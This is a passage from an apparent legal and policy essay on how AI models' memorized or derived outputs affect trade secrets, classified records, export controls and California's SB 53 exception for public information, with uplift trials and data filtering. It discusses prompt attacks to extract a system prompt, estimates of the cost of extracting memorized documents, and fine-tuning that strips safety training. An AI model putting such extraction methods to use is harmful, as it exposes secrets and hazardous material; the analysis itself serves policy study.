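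Hrdy describes an empirical study with Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster that suggests judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI for the task.

The best-known dispute over prompting concerns a system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider gives its model, rather than memorized training data. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, calls its system prompt a "crown jewel" trade secret. It sued Pathway Medical and Doximity, alleging that they used prompts to attack its system. According to Hrdy, both defendants asked for dismissal, Doximity then bought Pathway, and by late October 2025 only the case against Doximity remained.

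Chambers compares OpenEvidence's system prompt to source code. The comparison works if the prompt is hard to obtain. If the system readily repeated it, the prompt would be more like a software feature that is visible on the screen. Hrdy notes that some courts have held that a company loses secrecy by releasing such features without confidentiality terms. If OpenEvidence won, the ruling might not help the owner of a leaked document much, because OpenEvidence wrote its own prompt, controls the service and can make users accept its terms.

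### When a model can work the secret out

A model may also derive a secret that was not in its training data. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the trade secrets attorney John F. Marsh predicts that AI's ability to process large amounts of data will broaden what courts consider too easy to obtain.

Sprankling goes further and argues that courts will inevitably judge whether information is "readily ascertainable" by what AI can do. For example, an advanced system might work out the formula for Coca-Cola from the published list of ingredients and existing research on its aroma compounds. Sprankling thinks the formula would then lose all protection.

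The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, is more protective. It says a secret is not readily ascertainable just because somebody could in theory reconstruct it from scattered references in published materials. Sprankling replies that this rule made sense because finding and combining the references would take a person a lot of time and money. If an ordinary chatbot can do the work in a minute, that justification largely disappears.

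This reply is convincing for customer lists, because a competitor can check a list by calling the people on it. It is less convincing for a formula. Even if one of 50 plausible recipes suggested by a model is correct, the competitor would still have to test them to ascertain the formula. Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025) makes a different objection, that courts might continue to protect information that people can reach only with advanced technology. That argument will weaken as the technology becomes routine, since courts look at how much time, effort and expense a competitor would need.

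Hindsight can also skew the test, because a defendant who already knows the secret can write a prompt that leads the model toward it. A fairer test would use prompts from skilled people who have never seen the secret, and a model whose training ended before the leak. If that model reliably described the process when asked plain questions, the process would have been readily ascertainable regardless of the leak. If only later models could, they probably learned it from the leaked document or from discussions of it.

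A competitor who gets the process from the earlier model has a strong defense, because independent development is a proper means. Chambers expects AI to make it harder to say what counts as independently developed. If the model may have trained on the leak, for example, a competitor might sincerely believe that it had invented the process when it was repeating a stolen document.

The scattered procedure raises only the issue of independent discovery. A company that had privately combined the published steps could claim the combination as a trade secret, at least until widely available models could reliably combine them too.

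### The leaked process document

Whether the leaked process document is still a trade secret depends first on the week it spent on the forum. Under *Bunner*, the secret could survive if the forum was obscure and few people in the industry saw the post. A court that followed *Lerma* might decide the secret was already lost, since the documents in that case had been online for only a few days longer. Assume the secret survived the week and a model then trained on the post.

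Suppose an open-weight model reproduces the document whenever somebody asks how to carry out the process. The secret is then probably lost in the United States, the EU and England, because a competitor could get it with little effort and no inside knowledge. The employee's wrongdoing would not preserve trade secret protection, just as the anonymous posters' wrongdoing did not preserve it for the documents in *Netcom*. The company could still seek damages from the employee, and from any competitor who knowingly used the document before it became generally available. A court might also bar such a competitor from using the process long enough to cancel its head start.

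The result could be different if the model reproduces the document only when a prompt includes its exact title or opening lines. Most competitors would not know what to ask for, so the document would probably remain a trade secret. Someone who had seen the original post could still extract the document, but would have trouble claiming not to know where it came from.

Now suppose that a hosted model reproduces the document once in 100,000 attempts. A competitor would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting it at least once. At 1,000 tokens per output and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the search would cost about $3,000. That is cheap for a valuable process, but on average only about three of the 300,000 outputs would be correct, and the competitor would have no easy way to recognize them. If the provider allowed only 100 attempts a day, the search would also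 take more than eight years.

The document would therefore almost certainly still be secret, even if the model had a million users. If each user happened to send a suitable prompt once, about ten would receive the document, and most of them would not know it was genuine. If a competitor did recognize it, US law can prohibit the competitor from using it, since the competitor would know it had acquired a secret by accident. The company should still ask the provider to block the text, to prevent such accidents and to show that it is taking reasonable measures.

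Finally, a model may give only the gist of a document. A summary does not count as memorization, but it can still give away a trade secret if the secret's value lies in the idea rather than the wording, as it often does.

If a secret's value lies in exact temperatures and quantities, a summary that omits them leaves it largely intact. The judge in *Netcom* reasoned similarly that press articles hinting at the church's materials did not necessarily destroy the secrecy of the complete courses. But some secrets fit in one sentence, as the soy fiber result on the *Klopfenstein* posters did. If a company had kept that result secret, a model that reliably included the second extrusion in its output would have disclosed it, even without reproducing a line of the company's document.

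## Classified and export-controlled information

Unlike a trade secret, a leaked classified document keeps its status until an authorized official releases it, even if newspapers around the world have printed it. But governments mostly stop controlling unclassified technical information once someone publishes it.

### Secret until officially released

The clearest version of the first rule comes from cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified records. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a historian sought records about Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo who had disappeared in 1956. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out a test for when earlier publicity forces an agency to release a record. The requester must identify an earlier disclosure that matches the information requested, is as specific, and became public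 through "an official and documented disclosure". The court still applies this test (D.C. Circuit, 2021).

A disclosure by another part of the government usually doesn't stop an agency from withholding information. In the D.C. Circuit's *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), the CIA could refuse to confirm its relationship with Eduardo Frugone even though the federal personnel office had acknowledged it. In *Public Citizen v. Department of State*, Ambassador April Glaspie had testified to two congressional committees about her meetings with Saddam Hussein, but the State Department could still withhold its documents about them.

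Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. After WikiLeaks published State Department cables, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested 23 of them. The department withheld 12 and released 11 with parts blacked out, and in 2012 a federal judge ruled for the department. Anyone could compare the released cables with the leaked ones, so the redactions mainly showed which passages the department considered sensitive.

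Information can stay classified after it leaks because official confirmation can do further harm. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a detention site in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it did. The Court reasoned that confirmation from CIA insiders would remove any remaining doubt and could damage relations with foreign intelligence services. A foreign government reading a leak, like someone extracting text from a model, can't be sure the information is genuine until an official source confirms it. The rule also prevents a leaker from declassifying a document by posting it.

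A model that has memorized a leaked cable does not make the cable officially public, even if it returns the exact text every time. A matched comparison could show that the model trained on the text, but the text might be a forgery that circulated online. The government could ask the provider to block a particular passage, but the request would suggest that the passage is genuine.

The acknowledgment test determines only what an agency must disclose. It doesn't by itself prohibit a developer or reader from repeating leaked information, though other laws may.

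### Public facts that become secret together

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) raised the harder question of whether a writer can create a secret by combining public facts. The government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance. Morland had used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

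The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it. Even a private citizen's idea can therefore be secret from the start, and lawyers call such information "born secret". The government argued that parts of the article were not public, and that even public facts could become dangerous when somebody selected and combined them. The magazine answered that repeating public information would do no harm, and that the First Amendment almost never allows a court to stop publication in advance.

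Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it contained concepts that were not public and could help a country avoid dead ends. He weighed the harm to press freedom if he wrongly ruled against the magazine against the nuclear war that might result if he wrongly ruled against the government. Because Warren found that some of the concepts were not public, the ruling only weakly supports the claim that assembling public information can alone create a secret.

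A researcher for the ACLU then found relevant reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in force. Under patent law, documents on open shelves with a usable catalog would probably have counted as public even if they had been put there by mistake. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on the argument about assembled facts.

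In *United States v. Heine* (1945), however, a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogs and conversations and sent them to a company in Germany. The court reasoned that people may send abroad whatever they may lawfully spread at home.

The legal status of the scattered procedure depends largely on its subject. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items do not. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not normally cover what a private company's model assembles from published papers. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit, so a model could in principle assemble restricted information about nuclear weapons that it had not memorized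 and that none of its sources contained.

### Export rules and publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control technology with both civilian and military uses. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology from the regulations once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can happen through a library, an open subscription, a conference the interested public can attend, or a website anyone can visit.

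The definition does not require that material be indexed, be online for a minimum time or have any readers. The Reed College theses, which patent law treated as inaccessible because nobody could find them by subject, would probably count as published under this definition. The definition also does not state that the person who published the technology needed permission.

An older official question-and-answer supplement, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, gives the example of a scientist who wants to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal. The scientist needs no license, because the rules don't cover technology that the transaction itself makes public.

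Export rules differ from the official acknowledgment test mainly because the two govern different people. Under the acknowledgment test, a government agency decides whether to release its own record, and it knows what it has released before. Export rules determine when private people need a license, and breaking them can be a crime. An engineer can check whether a document is on an open website, but often can't find out whether the person who posted it had permission. Requiring a license to email that document abroad would also achieve little, since foreigners can already download it.

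The government makes exceptions when it thinks information should stay controlled after publication. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files posted online that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun. In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before it took them down. The exception for gun files, added in 2020, applies even though copies are still in circulation.

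### Whether the release had to be authorized

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology but exempt information in the "public domain". The definition in force in February 2026, as given in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, lists several ways information can enter the public domain, including bookstores, open subscriptions, public libraries, patents and certain conferences. NASA's *ITAR Definitions* quotes another, public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

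The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a new definition of public domain. The Export Law Blog objected that information already on the internet or in a library would count as public only if the government had approved its release. A reader who found a picture of a B-52 bomber online would have had to know whether the picture's release had been approved before sending it abroad. The definition in force in 2026 still has the list from before the proposal.

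Under that list, only one route seems to require approval, so a book on sale in ordinary shops should qualify without it. But the list does not mention websites, so an online leak fits most naturally under the route that requires approval. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* gives a broader summary of the rule that includes websites without access controls. An exporter who relied on that summary for an obviously leaked document would be taking a risk.

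### A controlled document in an open-weight model

Suppose the leaked process document describes how to make a part that the EAR control. It was on an open forum for a week, so under the text of the EAR it has probably been published. Taking the page down does not change that, because the test is whether somebody "has" made the technology available. If the document has been published, it makes no difference whether a model memorized it. The company could reply that a "confidential" stamp was a restriction on further dissemination, but the forum placed no restriction on readers.

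The model matters if the document was never on a public site. For example, a supplier might have given the document to a data broker without permission, and a developer might have bought the broker's collection, trained a model on it and released the weights. Under the EAR, public dissemination "in any form" counts as publication. That could include a copy in a model's weights, so the document would arguably now be published.

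Still, the public has to be able to get the document. Under the EAR, letting a foreigner inspect an item releases technology only if the inspection reveals the technology. By analogy, a document has been published if a model returns it in answer to a plain question, but probably not if extracting it takes a 50-token prefix. The EAR also restrict people from passing on passwords and decryption keys when they know that this will release controlled technology. Deliberately circulating the one prefix that extracts the document would be similar, although weights are not encrypted files.

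The table applies the three US tests to an unclassified document. Its answers are inferences, because no court has applied any of the tests to memorized text.

| How the document got out | Must the agency release its copy? | Published under the EAR? | Public domain under ITAR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible agency posted it online | Yes, for the same specific information | Yes | Yes |
| An employee leaked it to an open website | No | Probably | Doubtful without approval |
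| An open-weight model returns it in answer to a plain question | No | Probably | Doubtful without approval |
| An open-weight model returns it only from a long prefix | No | Probably not | Probably not |

(The first column assumes the agency has a valid exemption.) Who put the document into the training data therefore matters a great deal for the government's own records and for military technology, but much less under the EAR. A classified document can't become "published" under the EAR because the definition covers only unclassified technology.

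Under the EAR's approach, a developer that sent the weights to a single foreign customer might have exported the document without a license, while one that released them to everybody would have published it. The government would then have lost export control over a document whose owner never agreed to publish it, though the owner might still have a trade secret claim. This odd result is a good reason to ask who released the information, at least when the developer knew or should have known what was in the training data.

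### Guidance on model weights

US guidance has mostly concerned the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created export category 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not control weights that somebody had "published", as the EAR defines the term. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, quotes the department as explaining that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish such weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks", which left room to change the policy later.

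The post states that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. That is probably right for models under a permissive license, but some developers attach conditions to redistribution, and technology qualifies under the EAR only if there are no restrictions on its further dissemination.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and noted that it had never been enforced. The general definition of "published" does not depend on that rule, so a developer can still rely on the definition. But neither text addresses the possibility that published weights contain a controlled document that nobody meant to publish.

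Meanwhile, the department had applied export controls to hosted models. An order of June 12, 2026, required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. According to another Lawfare article, the order was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips, and it cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day, under a license that lets anyone use and share them.

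The order concerned what the models could do, not what they had memorized. But it treated access to a hosted model as an export even though many people could already subscribe, which suggests that offering a model to the public as a service does not make it "published". Free speech law may also limit such controls. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment safeguards either way.

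### China's draft export controls

China proposed a different arrangement on October 16, 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, along with others in biotechnology and solar power. Its commerce ministry explained the draft in an interview carried by the news site ifeng (凤凰网), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The controls would not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. New open-source releases would get automatic licenses, approved almost as soon as a company applies.

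The difference from the US approach is small in practice but matters in principle. Publishing technology takes it outside the EAR, whereas China's draft requires a company to get a license first, even if the license is automatic, so the government could still intervene. An interim system already works this way. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an October 22 announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), public comments were due by November 15, and companies must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

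The ministry also treated hosted models in the opposite way from the US order. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. If such a model had memorized a controlled document, a foreign user might extract the document without anyone exporting the model, though passing on the document could still break other rules.

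China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A regulator could apply this ban without showing that the model had memorized any of the data or that anyone could extract it. The ban would be much easier to administer than an extraction test, but it would also cover models that reveal none of the data.

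The ministry did not explain whether a leak counts as one of the "similar means" by which technology enters the public domain. It also stated the exemption only when discussing AI. If the leaked process document described a listed solar manufacturing method, the owner could not assume that the method's presence in an open-weight model exempted it from control.

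## Hazardous knowledge and the exception for information that is public elsewhere

US export rules stop covering most technology once somebody publishes it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has a similar exception for dangerous information, but only if the public can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

### The exception in SB 53

SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk" and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

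Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
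- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition then leaves out risks from a frontier model's output when the same information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". Foundation models do not count as public sources for this purpose. Foundation models are general-purpose models of any size, including many that are too small to be frontier models.

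The exception matters mainly for weapons assistance, because the other two items concern what a model does rather than what it tells people. This law would never cover a memorized phone number or a passage from a novel, and it would cover the leaked process document only if the document could help somebody cause a disaster on this scale.

SB 53 also doesn't make developers pay for harm that their models' outputs cause. A developer that wrongly relies on the exception may leave a risk out of its assessments or fail to report an incident, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

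### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The exception began in SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The earliest version of SB 1047 had no exception for public information. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 text as covering capabilities that could enable mass casualties or similar harm, if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This counterfactual test compares the world with the model to the world without it, so it can count the time and skill a model saves as well as the facts it supplies.

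In June, an Assembly committee replaced that comparison with a sentence excluding harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" (marked-up bill in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The sentence didn't restrict the source, so information available from another AI model could have qualified.

By August, the legislature had narrowed the exception. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) required the information to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" and excluded covered models and their derivatives as sources. Covered models were those that cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions, so a cheaper model could still have served as a source.

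The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the exception limited the bill to marginal risks and left out bioweapon instructions that are "easily googleable". It adds that, to decide causation, judges would often have asked separately whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

In a discussion of *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the words "ordinary person" could make a developer liable for repeating public information that an ordinary person couldn't have obtained. That is a correct reading of the text. The wording is too narrow if the exception is meant to protect people who repeat published facts, but it makes sense if the aim is to exclude cases where the model adds nothing, because a model adds a great deal when it gives an ordinary person what only a specialist could have found.

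SB 53 initially had no such exception. The July 2025 version, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covered any incident that involved a "dangerous capability" and harmed more than 100 people. Amendments on September 5, less than a month before the bill became law, added the exception. The committee listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns", alongside the removal of mandatory audits. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, repeats the list. Neither analysis explains why the drafters chose the exception's wording.

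| Version | What is exempt or outside the definition | Sources that don't count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Harm not significantly harder to cause without the model | Covered models |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Information "otherwise publicly accessible" | None stated |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Covered models and their derivatives |
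| SB 53, July 2025 | No exception for public information | – |
| SB 53, as enacted | Information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" | All foundation models |

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same exception. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced much of the act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of catastrophic risk as copied from California's, and the amendment published by the New York State Senate repeats the exception word for word. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes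 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, also includes the exception.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal oversight of frontier models. The bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

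The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes California's exception but changes the definition of weapons assistance, replacing "expert-level" assistance with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adding cyber weapons to the list. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes both the exception and the "not publicly available" limit without explaining how they interact.

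The exception and the definition's phrase about assistance may not fit together well, because the exception does not count other foundation models as public sources, while the phrase has no such restriction. If anyone can download an open-weight model that gives a certain kind of help with a weapon, the developer of a new model could argue that this help is already publicly available. On that argument, the new model's assistance would fall outside the definition before the exception is considered. Congress could close this gap by adding the exception's restriction on sources to the phrase about assistance.

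Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a different bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block the release of some models, but no text had been published by mid-September. Anthropic has also circulated a draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An exception for public information would matter more in laws like these than in SB 53 because it could determine whether a company may release a model.

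### What "publicly accessible" could mean

SB 53 doesn't define "publicly accessible", and the tests from other areas of law could classify the same document differently. For example, a technical report might be on an open server, in a file whose name doesn't indicate its subject. Under the export rules, the report probably counts as published, because anyone may open it. Under patent law, it might not count as accessible, because a diligent researcher might never find it. It would almost certainly fail the test in the final version of SB 1047, since an ordinary person would be even less likely to find it.

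A developer would have a fairly weak argument that California chose the broadest of these meanings when it left out "ordinary person". SB 53 was a new bill rather than an edited copy of SB 1047, and the committee gave no sign that it had considered the difference.

The law's purpose suggests a narrower meaning. The definition concerns expert-level assistance, which is most valuable to non-experts. If only an expert could find the report, a model that gives its contents to anybody who asks removes a real obstacle. On this view, "publicly accessible" should mean accessible with the effort and skill one can expect from the people the law is meant to guard against.

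The drawback is that developers would have to guess what those people can do. A rule based on whether a page is open to everyone is much easier to apply, and developers can check that in advance.

The exception doesn't require that anyone authorized the publication, so a leaked document on an open website could qualify. A leaked classified manual would get the opposite result under the rule for government records.

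No state agency is responsible for settling these questions. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends updates to three definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but those definitions concern which models and developers the law covers. For now, each developer interprets the exception when it writes its framework. The Attorney General could challenge a developer's interpretation, and a court would then decide.

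### How similar the form must be

The word "form" matters because the June 2024 version of SB 1047 did not include it. If the exemption applied whenever the same facts were public somewhere, in any arrangement, the phrase "in a substantially similar form" would add nothing. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, so a model's organized set of instructions is probably not exempt just because each fact in it appears in a different paper.

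Less drastic changes are harder to classify:

- **Translation.** A report may be public only in a language that most users can't read. The content is the same, but the form is useless to them without a translator. If they would need another AI model to translate it, the exclusion of foundation models suggests that the report alone is not enough.
- **Simplification.** A model may turn a paper for specialists into steps a beginner can follow. The facts match the paper, but the beginner could not have used it.
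- **Correction.** A public document may contain an error that makes its method fail. A model that outputs the same document with one number corrected has produced a nearly identical text and a very different result.

The last example shows why measures of near-exact copying aren't enough to settle this question. Five changed tokens may be trivial in a novel, but in a technical document even one of them may determine whether the reader has a working method. It would be better to compare what each version lets the same reader do.

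### Why other models don't count

The exception does not treat foundation models as public sources. If it did, a company could publish the weights of a model that gives dangerous instructions found nowhere else, and every other developer could then leave that risk out of its assessments. The least cautious developer would set the standard for the rest. Later releases could lower that standard but not raise it, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

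The August 2024 version of SB 1047 kept only expensive models from counting as outside sources. A smaller developer could have trained a cheap model on a covered model's answers, and the cheap model might then have qualified as an outside source. SB 53 prevents this.

If millions of people already have the open-weight model, a new hosted model that gives the same answer may add almost no danger. The exclusion still requires the new model's developer to treat the answer as a potential risk. That burden seems acceptable in SB 53, where the main consequences are planning and disclosure. It would be harder to justify in a law that let the government block the new model.

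The exclusion is also easy to get around. If a user posts a model's answer on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so the exception, read literally, applies even though the information came from a model. A court could avoid this by reading "source" to mean where the information originated rather than where people can find it. But this reading would be difficult to enforce, because it is often impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a web page.

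### When the last outside source disappears

The exception applies if the information "is" publicly accessible, in the present tense, so its effect can change after a model's release even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a university posts a detailed report on a hazardous technique, and a frontier model memorizes it. While the report is online, the exception covers the model's copy. The university then withdraws the report as too dangerous, and the archives delete their copies. If no other source has the same information in a similar form, the exception no longer applies. Other models that memorized the report don't count as a source, since they are foundation models.

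Under patent law, the report would remain public forever. SB 53 is closer to privacy law here, which makes sense given SB 53's purpose. While the report was online, the model gave people little that a search would not, but once the report is gone, the model may be the only place to get its contents.

Information from a deleted page creates a catastrophic risk only if it amounts to expert-level assistance with a weapon and makes a material contribution to a disaster. The model must also be able to output it, and a passage that would take 10²¹ attempts to extract is not a foreseeable source of danger.

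Developers usually won't know when a page disappears. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to report on each new or substantially modified model, but it doesn't require them to monitor the sources they rely on. A developer could keep a dated list of those sources and check it at each annual review. If a source has disappeared, the developer could add a filter to a hosted model, but it could do very little about an open-weight model it had already released. This is a reason not to rely on a single obscure web page when deciding whether to release the weights.

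The rule also gives developers a legal reason to prefer that dangerous material stay online. A regulator might reasonably ask them not to treat a source as public if its publisher is trying to withdraw it, as when a university takes down a report.

### Why extraction is a poor measure of this risk

The exception applies most clearly when a model outputs an exact copy of a public document. The output has the same form as the source, so the risk is exempt as long as people can find the source. A long verbatim match is therefore good evidence for the developer under SB 53, although it would be a copyright owner's best evidence against the developer.

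The more worrying outputs don't match any document, so an extraction test would find nothing. A model can pick the two relevant papers out of hundreds, detect that one corrects the other, combine their results, and adapt them to the user's equipment. It can also answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong.

A model with a low extraction rate may still be able to help somebody build a weapon, and a model that has memorized a chemistry textbook may not be able to apply it to a practical problem. To find out how much a model helps, researchers have to give it to people and see what they can do with it.

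### Trials of people with and without models

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and internet access, and give another group only internet access. "Uplift" is the improvement that comes from the model. This comparison suits the exception fairly well, because the internet-only group can use most of the outside sources a developer would cite.

Anthropic described one such trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People using only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a dangerous level of assistance and released the model with stronger protections. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier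 than carrying it out.

A larger study from 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, beginners with models did better than experts without them.

Results from a real laboratory were much less striking. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without language models on five tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing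 task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

This trial is the best evidence that public information plus a chatbot doesn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't show that models make no difference. Only four or five people in each group completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a slight reduction to more than a doubling. They tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

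The trials suggest that models help a great deal with finding and reasoning about information, but how much of this help carries over to physical work is uncertain. The gap on written tasks matters more for the exception. Both groups could use the public web, so they should have scored about the same if access to the facts were all that mattered. Some of the gap may come from books and paywalled articles in the models' training data, but much of it probably comes from selecting, combining and explaining what was already public.

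The trials don't directly resolve the legal question. Running out of time doesn't show that the information is inaccessible, and someone planning an attack might have months rather than days. None of the trials was designed to test whether a particular answer existed elsewhere in a similar form.

### Removing hazardous text from training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used automated filters to remove documents related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

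The effect was also hard to undo. People who download an open-weight model can usually remove its safety training with a little fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. Filtering removes dangerous knowledge from a model but leaves most of its ability to read and combine documents. It therefore works best for an open-weight model running offline, and less well for a hosted assistant that searches the web.

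Later work points in the same direction. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering reduced a model's performance on questions about weapons by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, with little effect on other tasks. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though the models were far smaller than those SB 53 covers.

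These experiments expose a weakness in the assumption behind the exception. Most documents the filters removed came from the public web, so a developer could have described each one as publicly accessible. Removing them still made the models less able to help with dangerous tasks. Training on public documents evidently gives a model more than a second copy of each one.

Filtering also deals with the problem that arises when the last outside source is taken down. If the model never learned the university's report, it doesn't matter for SB 53 when the university removes it. Deleting a single page from the training data may fail, since a model can learn the same text from near-duplicates. A filter that removes the whole subject is more likely to catch those too.

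### What developers use as a baseline

Any claim that a model adds risk depends on a baseline of what people could do without it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but doesn't specify a baseline, and their frameworks have used different baselines.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI assesses whether a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year prevents a new model from seeming safe merely because last year's models were equally dangerous. The 2021 baseline has much the same effect as excluding foundation models from the comparison, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. But it also excludes anything people have published since 2021.

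Anthropic's original 2023 policy compared models with non-AI resources, such as search engines and textbooks. This comparison is the closest match to SB 53. It can take new publications into account without excusing one AI model because another provides the same information.

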